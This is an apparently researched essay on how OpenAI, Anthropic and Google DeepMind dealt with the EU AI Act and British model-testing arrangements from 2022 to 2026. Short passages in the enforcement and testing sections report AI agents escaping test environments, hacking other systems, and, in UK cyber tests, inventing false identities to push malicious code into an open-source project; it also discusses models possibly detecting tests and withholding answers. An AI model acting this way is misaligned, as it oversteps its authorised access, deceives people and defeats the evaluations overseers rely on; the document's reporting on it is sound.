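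On Friday Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the draft, still urged her colleagues to stand firm, saying that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way."

Breton had reason to hear a threat in Altman's remark about leaving the EU, even if Altman never meant to carry it out. A company that cannot obey a law does have to leave, but Altman said so to reporters while legislators were still drafting the law, and he named a change he wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) argued that he had only stated the obvious, and that OpenAI would never have given up a market of that size to Google.

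Reuters also reported that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels that week. OpenAI did not comment, and nobody has publicly explained why he cancelled. He most likely called off that visit and made another a week later, when he met Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Meijer reported in *EU's von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday* that a Commission spokesperson had announced the meeting on Tuesday 30 May. The Next Web (2023) gave the place as Brussels, and by Friday 2 June von der Leyen had posted a picture of the two of them.

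It is not clear that the threat won Altman the new appointment, because OpenAI had already been seeking high-level meetings in Brussels. The company met aides of Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, on 31 May, according to files released to Henning (2023), *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*. One file is a reply to OpenAI's request to see Vestager herself. That request has a lower reference number than a document the Commission registered on 11 May, so OpenAI had probably asked at least two weeks before Altman spoke in London. Breton arranged to see Altman in San Francisco in June to discuss the pact and how OpenAI would carry out the Act, according to Inquirer Technology's *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023).

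### What OpenAI had asked for in 2022

On 20 June 2023, TIME published internal Commission records it had obtained through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes three contacts, all before the tour.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, the first such meeting. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems, and a growing number of other systems, as high-risk by default. An official with direct knowledge of the contacts told Perrigo that OpenAI seemed afraid of over-regulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

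In September 2022, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. It wrote that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI said that because customers used GPT-3 through its servers, it could review who signed up and cut off abusers. It would refuse a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might accept one who wanted help wording a job advertisement. OpenAI also asked for specific changes to the draft AI Act, in several cases proposing replacement wording.

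The third contact was on 31 March 2023, when OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. Italy's privacy regulator announced the same day that it was blocking ChatGPT. An OpenAI employee stressed the value of "learning by operating", meaning releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. The company also told officials it could instruct the model to refuse requests about dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that users had already found ways around such refusals.

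Readers can compare the white paper with the text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. That text was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, although TIME called it the final text.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt a general-purpose system from the high-risk rules if its provider forbids high-risk uses, checks regularly for misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | Foundation models are not high-risk as such, but every provider has a separate list of duties and cannot escape them by forbidding uses | Partly met |
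| Drop an amendment classing systems as high-risk if they generate text, audio or video that people could take for genuine, and rely on labelling | The amendment is gone; providers must label content, guard against illegal content and summarise the copyrighted data used in training | Met, with new duties added |
| Allow safety updates without a new official assessment | Changes foreseen in the provider's first risk assessment need no new one; safety updates get no special treatment | Partly met |
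| Keep drafting job descriptions and exam questions off the high-risk list | "Advertising vacancies" becomes "placing targeted job advertisements"; the entry on assessing students hardly changes; any listed use counts only if it poses a significant risk | Largely met |
| Make it quick to add uses to the list or remove them | The Commission may add, change and remove uses | Largely met |

Under the significant-risk test, a company that thought its product posed no significant risk would notify the national authority, which had three months to object. A company that misclassified its product and sold it before the three months were up could be fined. Software that drafts job descriptions would probably have passed the test.

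OpenAI had the most success with its second request. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, read the white paper for TIME and concluded, "They got what they asked for." She thought OpenAI, like larger technology companies, talked about public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on systems that merely assist human decisions.

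Leufer also accused OpenAI of inconsistency, saying it boasted about its safety measures and asked politicians for regulation but refused when anyone proposed making those same measures the legal minimum. The white paper partly supports this, since OpenAI cited its existing controls as grounds for staying out of the high-risk class. But OpenAI's suggested wording would have set a legal minimum, though a low one, by making regular checks for misuse and reasonable countermeasures a condition of the exemption. Providers would largely have judged for themselves whether they met it.

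OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for the paper, that the draft Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson also said OpenAI had backed the late decision to give foundation models a separate category.

Chander's verdict fits that amendment better than the law as a whole. Parliament's separate duties covered every foundation model, whether its developer sold access or gave the weights away. Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, examine training data for bias, document their models for companies building on them, and register them in an EU database. OpenAI requested none of these duties in its white paper.

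The draft OpenAI was commenting on withheld the exemption from a provider with "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not investigating how their systems might be misused. The objection was a good one, and the change would have benefited the public as well as the company, but the Council kept the clause in the position it adopted that December.

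### Staff lobbying and the chief executive's visit

OpenAI employees made all of the company's specific requests to Brussels through ordinary lobbying, in person and in writing, at least eight months before Altman went there. Direct access came later, when Altman met prime ministers in May and von der Leyen in June.

The text hardly changed after those later meetings. Parliament's June version defined a foundation model in the same words its committees had approved on 11 May, and it kept the separate duties. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, had predicted this, saying that Altman was pressing his agenda in individual countries but would not change the direction in Brussels.

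It is harder to say whether OpenAI's staff caused the earlier changes, because others supported similar ones. Google, Microsoft and the US government made much the same case about general-purpose models. The Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, had already proposed letting the Commission take uses off the high-risk list, and OpenAI only welcomed the idea. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, already exempted some planned changes from a new assessment. The best evidence of OpenAI's own influence is the amendment on realistic content, where the company asked for a specific clause to be removed and it was. But the clause was so broad that it could have made almost any chatbot high-risk, so others also had reason to drop it.

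Meanwhile, OpenAI's own product was pushing legislators towards stricter rules. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. After its launch, they added a duty to summarise copyrighted training data. The European Parliament's official summary of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists this among the duties for systems "like ChatGPT".

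### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission spent the autumn of 2023 trying to merge their positions. In November the talks stalled over foundation models because France, Germany and Italy no longer wanted binding rules for them. Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) reported that the three governments supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". In their joint paper they proposed that developers publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

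OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman a few days earlier, and he returned within the week. Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's negotiators with Tudorache, said the episode showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, also saw it as an argument for strict rules, so governments in the Council were divided.

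France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. France's was Mistral AI, which former DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded in Paris that spring and which was the country's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives, from companies such as Siemens and Airbus, warned that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. In September the French government appointed O and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, to its advisory committee on generative AI.

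Mensch argued publicly that the EU should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models, a position close to the one OpenAI had taken in 2022. After negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in December, Macron still thought them too strict and warned that Europe might regulate things it would no longer invent.

Germany's counterpart was Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg. In early November 2023 it announced about $500 million in funding from backers including the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, publicly welcomed the investment as a step towards European independence in AI. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also opposed rules aimed at foundation models. Two weeks after the funding announcement, the German government signed the joint position with France and Italy.

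Unlike Altman, these companies had the backing of governments with votes in the Council and a national interest in their success. A former minister who knows the president can also raise a subject many times, whereas Altman had an hour or so during a tour. The public record does not show that either company caused its government's decision. Large manufacturers were making the same complaint, and ministers who had watched Europe miss out on earlier internet businesses needed little persuading. Italy, which had no comparable company, took the same side.

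Altman's May meetings with Macron and Chancellor Olaf Scholz may have contributed to their resistance, but domestic industry seems to have mattered more. Altman had also met Pedro Sánchez of Spain, yet Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, worked for a compromise that would put binding duties on the most powerful models.

In February 2024, after the deal on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. This angered several members of Parliament, because Mistral's supporters had presented lighter rules as a defence against American dominance. The partnership shows that the interests of European and American developers were closer than that argument implied. But the investment is not evidence that Microsoft had been behind the campaign for lighter rules, because it was small compared with the hundreds of millions of euros Mistral had already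 raised.

### The final rules

Negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models and that both apply to American companies operating in the EU.

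All providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, must also test them, including with simulated attacks. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

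The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

This threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. According to outside estimates, it was low enough to cover GPT-4, which would not have needed a licence under Altman's proposal. However, models already on the market by August 2025 got two extra years to comply.

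Smaller developers gained more from the last round of talks than OpenAI did. Parliament's June text required risk assessment from every provider of a foundation model, but the final Act requires it only for models in the upper tier. At the time of the deal, no European model was known to have crossed the threshold. Parliament's text had also explicitly excluded foundation models from the exemption for open-source software. Under the final Act, a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties on the list, unless the model poses systemic risk. Mistral had published the weights of its first model in September 2023. Meta and many academic researchers had asked for similar treatment and also benefited, but these changes are what one would expect if Mistral's access had worked.

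The French, German and Italian idea of self-regulation survived in a weaker form. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from industry and civil society. The Commission published the code in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply on 2 August. Unlike the November 2023 scheme, it is backed by binding law and fines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

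OpenAI has stayed in the EU. It opened an office in Dublin in 2023, and it writes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it contributed to the code and endorsed it. According to its customer guide, *EU AI Act*, the company publishes summaries of its training content, as the Act requires. Altman had warned in London of technical limits to what the company could do, but these have not stopped it from operating under the Act.

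### Enforcement in 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a provider that ignored the general-purpose rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. Both had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of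 both as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that such tests fall outside the law, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale. Parliament's text of June 2023 and the final Act both contain this exemption, and both exclude testing "in real world conditions" from it. The companies can argue that they ran the tests in closed environments, but the Commission can answer that the exemption ended when the agents reached other people's systems.

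## The Downing Street meeting and British access to AI models

On 24 May 2023, Altman went to 10 Downing Street with Hassabis and Amodei to meet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The same day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU, which was writing a law that would bind their companies. Sunak's government had decided against such a law two months earlier, so it could only ask the companies for what it wanted.

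### The joint statement

The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a short joint statement, is the official account of the meeting. Sunak and the executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary steps the labs were considering and ways for countries to cooperate on safety and regulation. Chloe Smith, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, also attended.

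The executives agreed to work with the government so that its approach kept pace with the technology, and to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with an initial £100 million. In the text, the promise to work with the taskforce follows a passage about using AI to improve public services, and the taskforce's work on safety comes afterwards as a separate point. The text does not mention early access to models or an international summit, and it contains no new rules. It cites the March white paper as the government's approach to regulation.

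The Press Association's report on the statement, LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023), led with the phrase "existential threats". It observed that Sunak had been "hardening his tone" since a self-described "pro-innovation" policy paper less than two months earlier. That paper had mentioned existential risk only as one of the improbable dangers that a central unit might track, but now the prime minister and the heads of three frontier labs had jointly used the phrase in a short press statement. *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), a Reuters report, led instead with the promised benefits and noted that Britain had chosen not to create an AI regulator.

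Readers of the statement could not tell who had raised the subject, which matters for judging whether the executives set the agenda.

### Sunak's questions and a problem of dates

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), published 20 months later, gives a fuller account. Sunak and his officials sat across the cabinet table from the three executives and some of their advisers. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November and got each of them to agree to let his government test new models before release.

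The declaration must be the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's letter was already public, but none of the three executives had signed it. The Center collected signatures before publishing its statement, so the executives may have signed by 24 May, and somebody may have shown Sunak the text. TIME's sources may instead have conflated two events. Sunak linked the statement to the meeting when he responded to it on 30 May, recalling that he had stressed the need for guardrails to AI companies the week before. No public source settles which explanation is right, so the exact question attributed to Sunak is weak evidence of what he was thinking that evening.

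The promise of access is better supported, because Sunak described it himself. In a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June, he said the labs had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Hassabis spoke at the same conference. Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reports that he called for "exceptional care" and more study of how the systems work, so that governments could set limits.

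Sunak also cited AI developers' warnings as a reason for his safety policy, telling the audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". Evidence of agenda-setting is rarely this direct. But the warnings were public, and Hinton, who had left Google in early May, was making them too, so Sunak could have heard them without meeting anyone.

### "Early or priority access"

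The promise of "early" or "priority" access was vague. "Early" suggests access before the public gets it, while "priority" could mean little more than being first in line for a finished product, and a company could claim to have kept the promise by offering either. Morrison asked all three labs how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating.

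TIME reports that officials had negotiated the wording of the deal on model access with the AI labs but left the technical details for later, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the deal meant. The companies might hand over the model weights, which would let officials run the models on secure government computers and ask about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets. They might instead just send a link to a model on their own servers, where company staff could watch every test.

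The British government asked the labs for their models' weights, and the labs refused outright. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If they gave one government a copy, others would ask for one, including governments that were not democratic. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because however well Britain guarded its copy, it could not have promised that no other country would demand the same.

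Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they had in mind by exchanging text with the models. Some conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. According to TIME, they also concluded that keeping the labs friendly mattered more than pressing them, because the government could lose its access altogether in a quarrel.

The remaining problem was that company employees might see the government's questions. A company could then adjust its model to pass the tests while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

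The arrangement depended on trust, since somebody who uses a company's server from outside cannot check what it records.

### Testing without the weights

Testers can learn a good deal from conversation alone. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the government's testing body, told TIME that testers can find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus by asking it about a harmless one. A model that gives detailed, correct advice on experiments with the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

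Testers can also give a model tools and watch what it does. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, British testers ran AI agents through 122 cyber tests, and in ten of them the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the testers found no harm to anyone.

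The testers did not need the models' weights, but they needed more access than a customer's account provides. They switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do, and they gave the models internet access. An ordinary user would have faced more restrictions, so the results are a poor guide to everyday risk.

Negative results are harder to interpret. Suppose a tester asks for help with a dangerous experiment and the model gives a wrong answer. The model may lack the knowledge, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have detected the test and withheld the right answer. A refusal is no more informative, because a cleverer request might get round it. With access to the model's weights, a tester could investigate some of these possibilities by retraining the model or examining its internals.

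| What a tester wants to know | Using the company's servers | With a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with a weapon or a cyberattack? | A success proves that it can; a failure proves little | Retraining can bring out abilities that questions miss, so a failure means more |
| Can users get round its safeguards? | Yes, by trying | Yes, and testers can see how easily retraining removes the safeguards |
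| Does it behave well only when it recognises a test? | Only indirectly, by varying the tests | Testers can look for signs inside the model, with methods that are still immature |
| What does it know about classified subjects? | Only by asking about harmless equivalents | Testers can ask directly, on a secure computer |
| Is the public getting the model that officials tested? | Testers mostly rely on the company's word | Testers can compare the public model's answers with those of their own copy |

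For this reason the British testers look for dangers and do not certify models as safe. Irving told TIME that the science was "not strong enough" to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the labs. In January 2025 his organisation lacked the equipment and the right specialists to study model weights, so winning the argument in 2023 would have helped it less than the table suggests. Irving said he would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if the organisation ever needed them.

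As a middle option, a company can keep the weights but open more of its system than customers can see. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the government described this kind of "deep system access" in September 2025, and weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their work with the British and American testing bodies. Both companies took part voluntarily.

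### Which models the companies handed over

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before it existed, only the companies could run safety tests on their models, and they had a commercial reason to carry on whatever the results.

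The institute was slow to get access to the models it most wanted to test. In the spring of 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let it test their next models, although both were about to release them. Anthropic had not done so either, and its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

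OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been at Downing Street, but Meta had not. Google had already let the institute test Gemini Ultra before its launch, though the public did not learn this until TIME reported it in 2025.

In May 2024, a year after the meeting, the House of Commons science committee still could not establish whether the institute could get unreleased models. It was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not, and wrote that this would undermine the institute's mission "if true", according to Computer Weekly. It asked the government which models the institute had tested, what it had found, and whether developers had changed anything as a result. The committee also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons, according to the committee's press release on Wired-Gov. By then critics were judging the companies by the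 testing agreement made at the Bletchley Park summit rather than by the looser promise of May 2023.

Delivery improved later that year. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

| Model | Company | Did British officials test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2024) | Google | Yes; two people told TIME that the test found no significant new risks |
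| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Anthropic | Yes, according to the company |
| o1 (2024) | OpenAI | Yes, according to the company |
| Gemini 3 (2025) | Google | Yes, according to a question in Parliament |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Anthropic | No |

By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), but that total includes open models that anybody could download. The government does not publish a full list of the models it has seen early. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models as Google had to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities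 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

This secrecy makes the institute's usefulness hard to judge. Joint British and American tests found that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards of one version of Claude, which is worth knowing before a release. But the institute often does not publish its results, and it usually does not disclose whether a company acted on them. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing how to break a safeguard would help people break it, but that does not justify withholding whether a company fixed the problem.

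### The AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it not to concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using Claude in public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Amodei had agreed to help with public services in 2023, and his company was now supplying the government while also submitting to its tests. The partnership was not exclusive, and neither side mentioned money.

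Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to regard discrimination as a priority. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI Safety Institute, insisted that it had focused on security "from the start". That oversimplifies its history, because Meyer pointed out that Sunak had also asked it to study societal risks and that it had invited grant applications on them.

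The institute has continued to study the loss of control over AI, although Meyer suspected that it would stop this work too. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the main subjects of its tests, and the agents that invented false identities in July 2026 are an example of this concern.

### Access in 2026

Testing is still voluntary. Narayan, by then minister for AI, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute was getting early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, the three companies that had promised it in 2023.

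Less than two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted set of partners without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that it still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that people in London had begun to fear that only Washington would review frontier models.

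An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official defending the request because "they're American companies". Anthropic did not comment, but it had written when announcing the model that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

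Narayan announced on 12 October that Britain had kept its early access after working with the Americans. He was "very confident" that the institute would test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

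The Downing Street promise depended on the companies being free to keep it. By 2026 the American government had shown twice in one year that they might not be, first with its temporary export controls in June and then with this request. The Commons science committee had warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for advanced AI, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

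### Labour's promised law

Labour, which defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, had promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Such a law could have made early access a legal duty. The new government repeated the aim in that month's King's Speech but named no bill, and two and a half years later it has not introduced one.

For much of 2026 ministers kept open the possibility of legislation. Narayan told MPs in July that it might eventually form part of the government's approach, and in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026).

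A week after that speech, the government proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would go much further, letting officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refused. On her reading, the bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The bill had not passed by 30 November. Even on the broadest reading, it concerns cyber security, whereas Labour's promise covered the most powerful models as such.

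*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator, and that goodwill does not guarantee access before release or action when its testers and a company disagree about a risk.

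On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of AI models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might pass such a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worry that the institute could lose its early access if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants an international agreement first and hopes to get one while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

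Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience gives his argument some support. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States, and 7% in Britain. Most models therefore reached the EU on time despite its binding AI law, and some were delayed or withheld in Britain even though it has no such law. Britain is a much smaller market, though, so a company would give up less by leaving it.

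Byrne's remedy, a condition on British sales, would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations.

### Influence or dependence

TIME credits Britain with being the first country to reach such an agreement with the frontier labs. The United States signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic only in August 2024. Sunak had no legal power over these companies, and two of the three were based in California, yet he secured a promise that his officials turned into a working test programme. On this view, direct access served the government at the 24 May meeting, because the prime minister met all three chief executives and only they could grant what he wanted.

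But the promise required little of the companies. OpenAI had invited outside experts to probe GPT-4 before anyone asked, and a government test brings a company free expertise and some credibility. When officials asked for a larger concession, the model weights, the companies refused and the government gave way. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. An institute that has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests will hesitate to embarrass them.

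In November 2024 two of the institute's leaders, Jade Leung and Oliver Ilott, wrote that its tests gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". By December 2026 a minister was arguing against intervening mainly on the grounds that Britain might lose access to models. This is the best evidence for the second reading. The dispute over weights is weaker evidence because the government gave up something it could not yet have used.

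The meeting did not cause Britain's dependence on American AI companies. Britain had no frontier lab under its own control in 2023 and has none now, since Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Without Sunak's deal, ministers would have had the same fear of losing access and known less about the models. But ministers can be blamed for leaving the deal voluntary while Labour's promise of a law was fresh and Washington was not yet telling companies to hold models back.

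Andy Burnham, the prime minister since 2026, has continued to seek cooperation from AI companies. In late November he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis, urged AI companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

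## The agenda of the Bletchley Park summit

Two weeks after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, the prime minister announced that Britain would host the first major international summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate north-west of London where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The government focused the summit on frontier AI. Most complaints about AI until then had concerned simpler systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, but the government largely left those systems to other forums. It published dated documents on most of its preparations, so outsiders can trace how the summit's subject narrowed.

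### From Washington to Bletchley Park

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions the meeting with the three lab chiefs, the G7 leaders' discussions at Hiroshima, and the extinction statement, in which experts had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity. Hassabis and Amodei both supplied approving quotations. The press release also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. The summit's subject was still broad at this point, covering "the risks of AI, including frontier systems".

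On 10 August, the government chose Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black to prepare the summit as the prime minister's representatives. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups, and chaired a state agency that funds research. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had prepared G7 and G20 summits for Britain. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* described the event as the first global AI safety summit to focus on frontier systems. Two weeks later, the government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* gave the venue and dates.

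The UK government published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. Three mentioned frontier AI: a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international cooperation on its safety, and measures that individual organisations should take. The other two concerned joint research and the potential benefits of safe AI, and none of the five included a call for a treaty or a law.

The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two main concerns: misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The summit would leave out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, which the government considered "best addressed" through existing international processes and national policies. To keep the discussion small, the government planned for about 100 participants.

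By 16 October the summit's subject had widened a little. The first day's programme, set out in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), consisted mainly of eight roundtables. Three dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control. A fourth was on AI's effects on society, including elections, bias, crime and inequality. The remaining four covered what developers, national policymakers, international bodies and scientists should do, with licensing among the topics for the policymakers. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met other ministers.

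Sunak was also negotiating the text that countries would sign. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that he wanted it to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". A week later the government published papers on the risks, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Officials could not rule out an existential threat, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*.

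Sunak presented the papers in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted the extinction statement in full, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework" and announced an AI Safety Institute to test their models. He also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

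### Who chose frontier AI

The evidence that the executives influenced Sunak comes partly from Sunak himself. In the October speech he argued that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of these dangers, leaders had a responsibility to act. New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis had briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Hassabis defended the summit's focus the day before it opened, saying "You don't want to wait till the eve of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to discuss its risks, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

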